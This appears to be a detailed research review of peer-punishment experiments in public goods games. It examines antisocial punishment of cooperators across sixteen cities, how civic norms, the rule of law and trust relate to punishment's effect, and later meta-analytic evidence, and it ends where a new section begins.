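# When punishment supports cooperation and when it does not: the role of existing civic norms

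## How punishment is studied in cooperation games

In cooperation experiments, peer punishment means paying some of one's own money to reduce another group member's earnings. Economists and psychologists have studied it for more than two decades, mostly in laboratories where small groups of strangers decide how much to give to a shared project. In many of those experiments, people give more once they can punish, but it is less clear why. The power to punish may produce cooperation by making selfishness expensive, or it may only strengthen cooperation among people who already agree on what deserves punishment, and do little good, or some harm, among people who do not. If punishment needs prior agreement, anyone writing rules for a group will have to do more than give its members the power to punish, whether they are farmers sharing a forest or AI agents that can sanction one another.

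### The game and its payoffs

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from the public goods game. Each member of a group receives an endowment and chooses how much of it to put into a common project that pays everyone, though a token put in returns less than a token to the giver. In the version that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) used for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, four players receive 20 tokens each, and every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A player i who gives g_i therefore earns

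$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4)$$

A member who gives a token loses 0.6 on balance, whatever the others do, while the group as a whole gets back 1.6. A free rider is a member who gives little or nothing but shares in what others provide. A free rider who keeps all 20 tokens ends up with 12 more than if they had given them all.

The version with punishment adds a second stage, in which players see what each of the others gave and may each assign deduction points to anyone else in the group. Each point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target. Four points cancel the free rider's 12-token gain, and a fifth would turn free riding into a loss.

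| Situation | Free rider earns | The others earn | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give 20 | (none) | 32 each | 128 |
| One gives nothing, no punishment | 44 | 24 each | 116 |
| One gives nothing, one cooperator assigns four points | 32 | 20 for the punisher, 24 for the other two | 100 |
| Nobody gives | 20 each | (none) | 80 |

Punishment therefore makes the group poorer in the round where it happens. The group can benefit only if punishment leads people to cooperate more afterwards, or if the threat alone is enough to make them cooperate.

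A purely selfish player would never buy deduction points. In the last round, punishing can't influence later behaviour, so it only loses the punisher money. Everyone expects no punishment and gives nothing. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the option to punish should change nothing. Fehr and Gächter (2000) tested that prediction in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, with 112 students in Zurich and the same endowment, group size and return as above. Unlike in the earlier design, each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10 percent, and points became more expensive as a punisher bought more of them. (Against a lone free rider holding 44 tokens, three points cost 4 tokens and removed 13.2, or about three tokens for each one spent.) Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In groups that the experimenters reshuffled every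 round, the average contribution was 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. In groups that stayed together, it was 7.5 without punishment and 17.0 with it, and 82.5 percent of the people in these groups contributed their full endowment in the final round with punishment.

In 2002 the same two economists published an experiment on what they called altruistic punishment, in which participants paid to punish others despite gaining nothing material from it. Cooperation flourished when participants could punish and broke down when they could not. The evidence suggested that negative emotions towards free riders motivated the punishment. Fehr and Gächter (1999), the working paper behind the first study, had already reported this motive and found that the emotions were stronger the less a free rider contributed relative to the others. Together the experiments made peer punishment the standard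 explanation of cooperation among strangers.

In their review *Punishment*, Raihani and Bshary (2019) question whether punishment itself reforms free riders, as that explanation assumes. In the fixed groups of the Zurich experiment, low contributors raised their contribution in the round after a sanction in 89 percent of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average. But a low contributor in a generous group may simply be moving towards what the others give, as would a conditional cooperator, someone who contributes more when they expect others to contribute more. In several two-player experiments, punishment had no further effect on the cheat once the analysis accounted for whether the partner had cooperated.

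### Who pays, and whether it is worth it

Punishing is itself open to free riding, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem. Suppose one cooperator spends the four tokens to punish a free rider, who then gives all 20 in the next round. Each of the other three members earns 8 tokens more than before, including the two who paid nothing. If the group stays together, the punisher gains too, but would have gained more if somebody else had punished. If the group changes every round, the gains go only to other people. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* explains that cooperators who do not punish end up better off than those who do, so people can fail to provide punishment for the same reason they fail to provide the public good. Angry people presumably do not make this calculation, which is why the finding about emotions mattered so much. Raihani and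 Bshary think the payoffs often resemble a volunteer's dilemma instead, in which acting is worth one person's while if nobody else will. Spending four tokens to gain eight, in a group that stays together, would be an example.

Contributions also make punishment look more successful than earnings do, because they leave out what punishment costs. Fehr and Gächter found that punishment lowered earnings in the early rounds and raised them towards the end, but they gave no overall figure. In *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004) calculated one from the original data. Over all ten rounds, participants earned less with punishment than without it. Members of fixed groups earned 23.74 tokens a round with punishment and 24.48 without, and members of reshuffled groups earned 18.98 and 22.24.

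The largest recent test also found that punishment raised contributions but lowered efficiency. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran 360 versions of the public goods game with 7,100 people, varying 14 features such as group size, number of rounds and whether players could talk. In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody contributes everything.

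### Punishing the people who give

Some of the lost money goes on punishing the wrong people, whom researchers define in two ways. Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. Under the other definition, punishment is perverse if the target contributed more than the group average.

Antisocial and perverse punishment usually overlap, but a punishment can be one without being the other. In a group whose members give 2, 6, 14 and 18 tokens, the average is 10. If the member who gave 2 punishes the member who gave 6, the punishment is antisocial, because the target gave more than the punisher, but it is not perverse, because 6 is below the average. If the member who gave 18 punishes the member who gave 14, the punishment is perverse, because 14 is above the average, but it is not antisocial, because the target gave less than the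 punisher. If the member who gave 2 punishes the member who gave 18, it is both. The distinction matters because members in most of these experiments never learn who punished them. The member who gave 6 can see that their contribution was low for the group, and may well take the punishment as a reason to give more, even though it came from someone who gave less.

Cinyabuguma and colleagues used a narrower definition of perverse punishment, counting only sanctions against a group's highest contributor. Even so, it made up 32 percent of all punishment points in the fixed groups in Zurich and 8.5 percent in the reshuffled ones. In the fixed groups, each point against a top contributor was associated with a drop of about 1.2 tokens in that person's next contribution, while each point against the lowest contributor was associated with a rise of about 1.0. Much of the punishment of top contributors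 looks like revenge. In two American experiments that the same researchers analysed, people who had been punished in the previous round accounted for at least 70 percent of the money spent on it. Others may want to finish ahead, which is easy to do by punishing because each point takes three tokens from the target and only one from the punisher.

### Three strengths of the claim about norms

So punishment helps or harms depending partly on where people aim it, and an obvious suspect for what guides the aim is the set of norms they bring with them. Herrmann and colleagues, who ran the game in sixteen cities and found no significant rise in contributions in five of them, concluded that the option to punish is "socially beneficial only if complemented by strong social norms of cooperation". That sentence can carry at least three claims of different strength:

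- (a) Norms decide whom people punish.
- (b) The gain from punishment rises with the strength of norms.
- (c) Without prior norms there is no gain.

Claim (a) concerns behaviour in the punishment stage alone. Data would support it if, in the same game, the share of punishment that falls on contributors shrinks as norms get stronger. The support would be stronger if experimenters could change a norm and the targets changed with it. The claim would fail if people everywhere punished the same targets, or if changing the norm left the targets as they were. Comparisons between societies cannot show which way the cause runs. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) makes this point about the link between antisocial punishment and low cooperation: the punishment may have reduced cooperation, rather than the reverse. When the researchers varied how common cooperation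 was in a two-person game, more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment. How often people cooperate is not quite the same as what they condemn, but the result is a reason not to infer cause from differences between societies.

Claim (b) is a statement about an interaction. Let C be a group's average contribution, P equal 1 if members can punish and 0 if they cannot, and N be the strength of the norm, which researchers should measure before anyone plays. Then

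$$C = \beta_0 + \beta_1 P + \beta_2 N + \beta_3 (P \times N) + \varepsilon$$

where ε stands for everything else. The coefficient β₂ captures what norms do unaided. *Human Pro-Social Motivation and the Maintenance of Social Order*, a working paper that treats social order as a public goods game, counts norms that people have internalised, with guilt and shame behind them, as a pillar of order in their own right. The gain from punishment is β₁ + β₃N, and claim (b) is that β₃ is greater than zero. Testing it takes the same game, with and without punishment, in many populations that differ in N. A clearly positive β₃ would support the claim. An estimate tightly around zero would refute it, and so would a negative one, which would mean that punishment does most where norms are weakest and stands in for them.

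The game needs to be the same in each country because its rules alone can change the effect of punishment. Alsobay and colleagues recruited from two online platforms and kept their procedures constant, so the differences between their settings came from the rules of the game. Punishment cut efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. The strongest predictor of its effect was whether players could communicate. A researcher who compares slightly different games in two countries could easily mistake the effect of a chat window for an effect of culture. β₁ and β₃ may also be quite different if the outcome is earnings instead of contributions.

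Claim (c) is stronger than claim (b). If N = 0 stands for a group with no norm of contributing, (c) requires β₁ to be zero or negative, whereas (b) can hold even when β₁ is positive. With β₁ = 1 and β₃ = 0.5, for example, punishment adds 1 token where N is 0, 2 tokens where N is 2 and 5 tokens where N is 8. One well-measured population with very weak norms and a solid gain from punishment would be enough to refute (c). Supporting it is much harder, partly because surveys of civic attitudes have no natural zero. On the ten-point scale that Herrmann and colleagues used, the countries in their sample scored between 6.91 and 9.79, so a claim about societies without norms extrapolates well beyond the data. Also, a gain that is not statistically significant does not show that the true gain is zero.

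Evidence also suggests that punishment can fail in a population in one game but work in another. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran two games in Southern Europe, where earlier studies had found a lot of antisocial punishment. In the standard game, antisocial punishment again undermined cooperation. In a version where the lowest contribution in the group set the outcome for everyone, punishment raised contributions substantially and left people better off. Participants did not acquire new civic norms between the games, which suggests that N is only part of the explanation. The result does not refute (c), because norms can be weak without being absent.

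### Amplifier or creator

These claims reflect two broader readings of what punishment does. On the amplifier reading, punishment raises cooperation only, or mainly, where good norms already prevail. Formal models give this reading some support, since they show that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour a group chooses to enforce, generous or not. On the creator reading, punishment can produce cooperation, and in time norms, where neither existed. Claim (b) fits the amplifier reading but, unlike claim (c), does not exclude the creator reading, because punishment may raise cooperation more where norms are strong and still raise it where they are weak.

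The Zurich experiment shows how hard it is to distinguish the readings using a single population. In one session, students first played ten rounds without punishment, and their contributions fell towards 2 tokens. Contributions jumped in the next round, when punishment was possible but nobody had yet used it. The threat of punishment raised cooperation where norms alone had not sustained it, which favours the creator reading. Yet the students seem to have known at once what the others would punish them for, which suggests that they already shared a norm but had no way to enforce it. In the sessions that ran in the opposite order, contributions in the reshuffled groups fell as soon as punishment was removed and settled slightly below 2 tokens. Ten rounds of enforced cooperation among changing strangers had not created a habit that lasted without enforcement. However, ten rounds is a short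 time for a norm to develop, and students from one university provide only one value of N, which is not enough to estimate β₃. Testing the creator reading requires longer experiments in populations with weak norms, with attitudes measured before and after.

Everything so far concerns peer punishment, where any member may punish any other at their own expense. Punishment by a central authority changes several conditions at once. In one form, called pool punishment, members pay into a fund for an enforcer, much as taxpayers fund a police force. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons* compared the two forms. In its pool punishment, a single tax also paid for punishing members who cooperated but would not fund enforcement, and nobody could target a particular person, so members could not take revenge in the usual way. Both forms are sanctioning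 institutions, meaning sets of rules about who may punish or reward whom, for what and at what cost. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the harm done by antisocial punishment is one reason modern societies shun revenge and leave punishment to the state. If so, an authority might still work in a place where norms are weak and peer punishment fails, though its officials would come from the same population.

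## The sixteen-city experiment on punishing cooperators

Most early research on punishment came from a few similar societies. In the United States and Western Europe, the option to punish had raised contributions in every experiment with fixed groups and comparable rules. Herrmann and colleagues ran the game in sixteen cities in fifteen countries to see whether people elsewhere would cooperate and punish in the same way. They did not, and in some cities participants punished generous members about as hard as selfish ones.

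### How the experiment worked

The 1,120 participants were undergraduates of similar age and middle-class background, and most did not know each other. This similarity made it more likely that differences between cities came from the surrounding societies. Participants played on computers in groups of four, with the payoffs set out above, and could assign up to ten deduction points to each of the other three members. Punishers stayed anonymous, so a low contributor who wanted revenge had to guess who was responsible. The obvious guess was the high contributors, because they had the most reason to punish free riding.

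Every group played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, keeping the same members throughout. Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni (2010) explain in *Culture and cooperation*, a later analysis of the same data, that the rounds without punishment always came first. The Zurich experiment had used both orders. With only one order, part of any rise in cooperation between the two halves could come from practice or the fresh start rather than punishment. This matters more for the size of the gain in any one city than for comparisons between cities, since all sixteen used the same order. By the time punishment became possible, each player had also watched the same three people for ten rounds.

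### What happened to contributions

Average contributions over ten rounds, out of a possible 20 tokens, were as follows. The last column is the difference between the published averages.

| City | Groups | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 10 | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 14 | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Nottingham | 14 | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Zurich | 23 | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
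| Seoul | 21 | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| St. Gallen | 24 | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Copenhagen | 17 | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Chengdu | 24 | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Bonn | 15 | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Minsk | 17 | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 38 | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Istanbul | 16 | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 11 | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 13 | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Riyadh | 12 | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
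| Athens | 11 | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

The cities fall into two clusters. Nine cities, all in English-speaking countries, Protestant Europe or East Asia, gained at least 5.3 tokens. The other seven, in former Soviet republics, Greece, Turkey and the Arabian peninsula, gained at most 2.4. Herrmann and colleagues found an increase that was at least weakly significant in eleven of the sixteen cities. Some samples were small. Athens and Dnipropetrovsk had eleven groups each, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain there.

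Ten-round averages also don't show how contributions changed from round to round. Without punishment, contributions fell over time in almost every city, while with punishment they held steady in about half the cities and rose in the rest. In a city like Dnipropetrovsk, where the two averages are nearly equal, punishment may therefore have stopped a decline without raising the average. It can't have had this benefit in Athens, Riyadh or Muscat, because contributions there were fairly stable even without punishment.

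Earnings differed far more than contributions did. Before deductions, a group's members earn an average of 20 tokens plus 0.6 times their average contribution. That is 30.8 tokens in Boston and 23.4 in Athens, a gap of about a third. After deductions, average earnings in the best and worst cities were more than 250 percentage points apart. Most of that gap must come from punishment, which reduces the earnings of both the punisher and the target.

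### Whom people punished

People punished free riders to a similar degree in almost every city, and the differences between cities were only weakly significant (p = 0.059). Antisocial punishment varied greatly between cities (p < 0.001). It was lowest in Boston and highest in Muscat, followed by Athens and Riyadh.

Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions in the rounds with punishment. The rank correlation is −0.90, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. These cities also tended to have a smaller increase in contributions compared with the rounds without punishment (−0.76), though there are exceptions. For example, Seoul had slightly more antisocial punishment than Dnipropetrovsk, yet contributions rose by 6.8 tokens in Seoul and by 0.3 in Dnipropetrovsk.

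Who gets punished probably matters so much because it determines whether giving more pays off. Each token given has a net cost of 0.6 tokens and each punishment point deducts 3, so giving another token pays off only if it reduces a player's expected punishment by more than 0.2 points. In Boston, participants spent an average of 2.74 points on someone who had given 11 to 20 tokens less than they had, and 0.96 on someone who had given 1 to 10 tokens less. If a player there who was about 15 tokens below each of the other three gave ten more, it would cost 6 tokens but reduce the punishment from each of the others by about 1.8 points, saving roughly 16 tokens in total. Where people punish high and low contributors alike, giving ten more tokens still costs 6 but doesn't reduce the deductions.

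Free riders behaved roughly as this arithmetic implies. In fifteen of the sixteen cities, people who gave less than the group average and were punished gave more in the next round, though the increase was statistically significant in only eleven. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its low contributors responded to each punishment point (a correlation of −0.87). Incentives may not be the only reason, since people respond even to sanctions that signal disapproval without costing them money. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that students in some cities may have felt less ashamed when punished for giving little.

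To go beyond city averages, the researchers also compared individual groups. They left out seven groups whose contributions never varied, and used the other 273 to estimate

$$\bar{C} = 5.06 + 0.78\,C_1 + 0.52\,F - 2.25\,A$$

C̄ is a group's average contribution in rounds two to ten with punishment, and C₁ is its average contribution in the first round with punishment. F is the group's average punishment of free riding, in points, and A is its average antisocial punishment. For a group that starts at 10 tokens with F equal to 1, the equation predicts an average contribution of 13.4 tokens if A is 0 and 11.1 if A is 1. Each point of antisocial punishment lowers the predicted contribution about four times as much as a point of punishment for free riding raises it.

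A second version of the analysis allowed each city its own average level of cooperation. The coefficient on antisocial punishment shrank from −2.25 to −1.26 but remained highly significant. More than half of the relationship therefore holds between groups within the same city. National norms, such as the average Russian's view of tax evasion, cannot explain why one Samara group punishes its cooperators more than another, because both groups share them.

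Neither version proves that antisocial punishment lowers contributions, because the punishment and the contributions come from the same rounds, and falling contributions can also provoke punishment. The definition also makes F and A depend partly on what people give. If all four members give the same amount, any punishment point counts as antisocial, because there is no lower contributor to punish.

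### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues expected a society's norms to affect whom people punish. If most people in a country strongly condemn free riding, they should be more willing to punish it and should see no reason to punish people who follow the norm. The researchers measured these norms of civic cooperation with the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples of residents how far they think various acts are justified. Their index combines the answers about evading taxes, claiming benefits fraudulently and dodging fares on public transport. A score of 1 means that respondents consider such acts fully justified, and 10 means that they consider them never justified. The countries in the experiment averaged 8.53, close to the average of 8.64 for the 81 countries with data, and their scores covered almost the whole range found in the world.

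The second measure was the rule of law indicator, a World Bank index of how far people trust and follow the rules of their society, especially regarding contracts, the police and the courts. In theory it runs from −2.5 to 2.5, and the countries in the experiment scored between −1.23 and 1.96. The argument for including it is that people who trust the police and courts to be fair and effective will frown on private revenge, while people who do not may see it as normal.

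The researchers then looked at how many points each participant assigned to each other member, separately for targets who had given less than the participant and for targets who had given as much or more. They controlled for everyone's contributions, the round and the participants' backgrounds. Because participants couldn't assign fewer than zero points, the researchers used a Tobit model, which estimates an underlying inclination to punish that leads to actual punishment only when it is above zero. The coefficients below describe that inclination.

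| Predictor | Punishment of free riders | Antisocial punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Civic norms, entered alone | +0.41 | −1.09 |
| Civic norms, with rule of law also in the model | +0.37 | −0.74 |
| Rule of law, entered alone | +0.16 (not significant) | −0.64 |
| Rule of law, with civic norms also in the model | +0.07 (not significant) | −0.62 |

People in countries with stronger civic norms punished free riders more and cooperators less. A stronger rule of law predicted less punishment of cooperators but did not predict punishment of free riders. With both predictors in the model, the inclination to punish cooperators was about 2.1 points lower at the strongest civic norms in the sample than at the weakest, and about 2.0 points lower at the strongest rule of law than at the weakest. These differences are sizeable, but the variation the model does not explain is also large, with a standard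 deviation of about 5.6 points.

Civic norms predict the punishment of free riders even though the cities barely differed in it. The test for differences between cities can easily miss a small, regular slope because it is designed to detect any pattern among the sixteen averages. Norms probably have some bearing on how hard people punish free riders, but too little to produce the large differences in contributions.

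This is the experiment's best evidence for the first of the three claims about norms, that norms decide whom people punish, though it is only a correlation. The evidence is less direct for the second claim, that the gain from punishment rises with the strength of norms. Weak norms go with antisocial punishment, and antisocial punishment goes with a small gain, but these two correlations don't guarantee that stronger norms go with a larger gain. Because the correlation between antisocial punishment and the gain is −0.76, norms and gains are certain to be positively correlated only if the correlation between norms and antisocial punishment across the same cities is more negative than −0.65. The two regressions do not estimate the β₃ defined earlier, which measures how the gain changes with norms. Estimating it would require relating the gain in contributions directly to civic norms.

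### Cooperation before punishment

The averages in the table are evidence against a simple version of the amplifier reading, in which punishment adds most where people already cooperate. Calculated for this report from those averages, the correlation between a city's average without punishment and its gain from adding punishment is −0.09, or −0.10 if the cities are ranked. Melbourne cooperated least without punishment and gained most, while Dnipropetrovsk cooperated more than every city except Copenhagen and gained almost nothing. Melbourne and Istanbul were within half a token of each other without punishment and seven tokens apart with it.

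Two features of the calculation could hide a positive relationship. First, generous cities have less room to improve, since nobody can give more than 20 tokens. Dividing each city's gain by the room it had left changes the correlation only from −0.09 to 0.12. Second, the average contribution without punishment is one of the two variables being correlated, and it is also subtracted to calculate the other, the gain. Random error in that average therefore pushes the correlation downwards. With only sixteen cities, the 95 percent interval around −0.09 runs from about −0.56 to 0.43, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible, but a strong one is unlikely.

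So punishment does not simply magnify existing cooperation. This is weaker evidence against the amplifier reading than it may seem, because contributions without punishment are a poor measure of norms. Conditional cooperators stop giving when they see others free ride and have no other way to respond, so a group whose members all disapprove of free riding can still end up giving very little. Something like this may have happened in Melbourne, where contributions nearly tripled once people could punish.

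Punishment magnified the differences between cultures. Gächter and colleagues sorted the cities into six cultural areas, mostly using a classification based on the World Values Survey. The area a participant came from explained 3.9 percent of the variation in contributions without punishment and 21.3 percent with it. In the two Arabic-speaking cities, the average contribution was 8.9 tokens without punishment and 8.5 with it, while in the three English-speaking cities it rose from 7.3 to 15.9. Even with punishment, differences between groups from the same area explained more of the variation, at 35.4 percent.

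Contributions in the first round with punishment, before anyone had assigned a point, are more informative. Herrmann and colleagues found that cities with lower contributions in that round later had more antisocial punishment, with a correlation of −0.78. One explanation is that the students already anticipated how others would punish. Gächter and colleagues mention earlier experiments in Russia and Switzerland which suggest that people can do this before they have played the game. A student who expects others to punish generous and selfish members alike has no reason to contribute much at the start. If this explanation is right, beliefs about other people would matter as much as a person's own values. Weber, Beranek and colleagues (2021), in *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies*, later traced most of the difference in cooperation between four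 countries to such beliefs.

However, the first-round figure reflects more than expectations, because participants had already played ten rounds with the same people, though without punishment. A group whose contributions had just collapsed might start low for that reason, and its members might still hold grievances from the earlier rounds.

### Why anyone would punish a cooperator

Herrmann and colleagues consider revenge a likely motive in most of the cities. If it is, people should punish cooperators more after being punished. Across all cities, the more punishment people had received in one round, the more antisocial punishment they handed out in the next, even after the researchers controlled for what both sides had contributed. In individual cities, the effect was highly significant in seven, weakly significant in two and not significant in the other seven. Revenge would also explain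 the link between antisocial punishment and the rule of law. But revenge requires an earlier punishment, so it can't explain antisocial punishment in the first round.

Some antisocial punishment may be well meant. A member who gave 5 tokens might punish another who gave 6, hoping that both will give more. In most cities, targets who had contributed more received less antisocial punishment, which is consistent with people trying to raise contributions that were still too low.

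Other motives are less friendly. Punishment is a cheap way to get ahead of someone, which would appeal to people who enjoy dominance or competition, or who want to earn more than others. Low contributors may also resent people whose generosity makes them look bad, a reaction psychologists call do-gooder derogation, or they may distrust the generosity. In some bargaining experiments, people reject offers that are more than fair, possibly because they suspect a catch.

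People may also punish cooperators out of a desire for conformity. If they want everyone to behave alike, they will punish anyone who gives much less or much more than others. Both conformity and resentment seem to imply that the most generous members should be punished most, which did not happen in most of the cities. Either motive could still explain the few cities where people punished high contributors as hard as low ones. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* notes that most of the evidence for the conformity account comes from public goods games, and suggests that larger groups may put more pressure on people to conform than pairs do.

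The last explanation is that people may be quicker to retaliate when an outsider punishes them. In societies that cross-cultural psychologists call collectivist, many dealings take place within close-knit networks of family and friends, whereas people in individualist societies deal more readily with outsiders. Everyone in the experiment was a stranger to the others, so students from collectivist societies may have seen the rest of their group as outsiders. A standard index of individualism did predict antisocial punishment. If this explanation is right, the same students might punish quite differently among friends or neighbours, and we could infer little from the results in Athens or Muscat about cooperation within a Greek village or an Omani family.

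### Formal and informal enforcement

Antisocial punishment was lower where the rule of law was stronger. Herrmann and colleagues infer from this that informal sanctions complement formal ones, meaning that they work better where formal enforcement also works well. If they are right, peer punishment is least useful where courts and police are weak or absent, which is where it seems most needed. Many scholars have argued instead that informal sanctions substitute for formal ones, because people in such places enforce agreements themselves.

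The inference goes somewhat beyond the experiment. The laboratory had no court or police force, and nobody varied the strength of formal enforcement while holding the society constant. Countries with a strong rule of law differ from the others in many ways that could affect how students treat strangers. Informal enforcement can also substitute for courts in more than one way. Neighbours may manage well without courts because they know each other and expect to keep dealing with each other, and anonymous students in a laboratory lack both advantages.

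### How much sixteen cities can show

The biggest statistical problem is the small number of countries. The regression on antisocial punishment uses 19,850 observations, but each country has only one score for civic norms and one for the rule of law, so there are at most fifteen different values of each. The researchers allowed for the fact that members of the same group influence each other, but not in the same way for other things students in one country have in common, such as how used they are to experiments or how they understood the instructions. The effects of norms and the rule of law are therefore probably more uncertain than the standard errors imply. The problem is worse because the cities fall into two clusters, nine with large gains and seven with small ones, and almost any national characteristic that separates the clusters will appear to predict the results.

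Herrmann and colleagues found that antisocial punishment varied with a range of other indicators that social scientists use to describe societies. In a commentary on the experiment, the economist Herbert Gintis proposed democracy as the characteristic that matters. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* reports that six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment rank high on civil liberties, political rights and press freedom, but that China ranks low on these and also had little antisocial punishment. With only fifteen countries, one exception matters a lot, and the data cannot show which characteristic is responsible. The two main predictors, civic norms and the rule of law, also overlap. When both are in the model, the coefficient of civic norms on antisocial punishment falls by about a third, while that of the rule of law hardly changes.

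The norm scores also describe the average resident rather than the students who played. Herrmann and colleagues reasonably argue that students pick up the norms of the society they grow up in, but undergraduates from middle-class families may differ from their compatriots, and by more in some countries than in others. Gächter and colleagues acknowledge that other social groups in the same country might cooperate quite differently, and that their analysis cannot explain where the cultural differences come from. Later researchers, including Andrews (2024) in *Who punishes?*, have re-examined the data.

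## Reanalyses and later tests of the sixteen-city result

Since the sixteen-city experiment, researchers have pooled results from more countries, reanalysed the original data and run different games in some of the same places. Psychologists have also experimentally varied a group's make-up or behaviour, which is not possible when comparing cities.

### Eighteen countries instead of fifteen

The broadest follow-up is Balliet and Van Lange's (2013) meta-analysis, *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*. It combined 83 comparisons between a public goods game with punishment and one without it, covering 7,361 participants in 18 countries. It included only experiments that followed Fehr and Gächter's procedure. The effect size for each comparison, d, is average cooperation with punishment minus average cooperation without it, divided by the standard deviation. The average d was 0.77, but the underlying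 effects varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.55. If they follow a bell curve, punishment would lower cooperation in about one setting in twelve.

Balliet and Van Lange examined whether trust explained this variation, and theory supported opposite predictions. People who distrust each other may contribute only if punishment gives everyone a reason to, so punishment would increase cooperation most where trust is low. But punishment could instead work better where trust is high, because people there may count on others to punish free riders, and those who are punished may see it as an attempt to help the group and feel guilty rather than angry. The researchers measured trust by the share of people in a country who say that most people can be trusted, adjusted to the age of typical participants.

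Punishment worked better where trust was high. An increase of one standard deviation in trust went with an increase of 0.33 standard deviations in the effect of punishment. Trust alone explained 11 percent of the variation in that effect. Adding the number of rounds, the group size and whether groups stayed together raised this to 38 percent, so the design of the game seems to have mattered more than trust did.

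Civic norms did about as well as trust in a model that included both, along with wealth, democracy and the three features of the game. The coefficients were nearly the same size, at 0.24 for norms (p = 0.073) and 0.23 for trust (p = 0.035), although only trust was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The table gives most of the country averages. The trust score is roughly twice the percentage of young adults who say that most people can be trusted.

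| Country | Comparisons | Effect of punishment (d) | Civic norms | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 | 2.14 | 8.95 | 94 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 1.76 | 9.09 | 106 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1.64 | 8.63 | 75 |
| Denmark | 1 | 1.12 | 9.31 | 166 |
| Switzerland | 10 | 1.04 | 9.17 | 123 |
| United States | 15 | 0.81 | 8.81 | 59 |
| United Kingdom | 15 | 0.70 | 8.73 | 59 |
| Belarus | 1 | 0.55 | 7.49 | 48 |
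| Turkey | 1 | 0.33 | 9.39 | 9 |
| South Africa | 1 | 0.22 | 8.41 | 34 |
| Ukraine | 1 | 0.08 | 7.55 | 61 |
| Russia | 7 | 0.03 | 7.80 | 57 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | −0.15 | 8.32 | 107 |
| Greece | 1 | −0.16 | 7.00 | 52 |

Neither trust nor civic norms predict the gain from punishment in every country. Saudi Arabia has high trust but no gain, and Turkey has the strongest civic norms in the sample but only a small gain. Trust is about equal in the United States and Ukraine, yet punishment worked far better in the United States.

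These averages also allow a direct comparison between a country's norms and its gain from punishment, which the sixteen-city paper did not make. Across the 17 countries with a norms score, the gain has a simple correlation of 0.63 with norms and 0.43 with trust. In the sixteen-city samples alone, the correlation with norms is 0.64. With so few countries, the 95 percent intervals (0.22 to 0.85 for norms and −0.06 to 0.75 for trust) are too wide to conclude that norms matter more than trust.

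The meta-analysis is not an independent test of the original finding, because 15 of its samples come from the sixteen-city study, covering every city except Muscat. For ten of the eighteen countries, including Greece, Belarus and Ukraine, it has no other samples. Of the four countries with a norms score below 8, only Russia has additional samples.

Those further samples come from Simon Gächter and Benedikt Herrmann, two of the three researchers who ran the sixteen-city experiment. They used one-shot games, in which groups of three played a single round. In six Russian samples of 105 to 205 people, d ranged from −0.17 to 0.18. In two Swiss samples it was about 0.3. The repeated game had produced 0.39 in Samara and 1.21 and 1.87 in the two Swiss cities. Punishment therefore had a smaller effect in one-shot games than in repeated games in both countries, and a smaller effect in Russia than in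 Switzerland in both kinds of game. Russia's average of 0.03 in the table understates the effect of punishment there relative to countries where people mostly played repeated games, though Balliet and Van Lange controlled for the number of rounds in most of their models.

There are also signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find no effect go unpublished. Small studies in the sample tended to report larger effects than big ones. A standard correction, which estimates how many weak results are missing and adds them back, inserted 12 studies and lowered the average d from 0.77 to 0.57. It adjusts only the overall average, but the bias could also exaggerate the differences between countries. The sixteen-city team published results from cities where punishment failed as well as from those where it worked, whereas each American, British or Dutch experiment had to be published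 separately. If journals preferred striking results, the published studies would overstate the effect of punishment in the countries that researchers study most.

This evidence supports the second claim about norms, that the gain from punishment rises with their strength, fairly well as a description of differences between countries. It supports the claim less well as an explanation, since trust, wealth and democracy overlap with norms. The third claim, that there is no gain without prior norms, looks too strong. Belarus has some of the weakest civic norms in the sample, yet punishment raised cooperation there by about half a standard deviation, with an interval of 0.29 to 0.80. But that estimate comes from one sample of 68 students, and some of the rise may be due to the order of play. Balliet and Van Lange did not analyse who received the punishment, so their work does not test the first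 claim, that norms determine whom people punish.

### Sorting the same punishments differently

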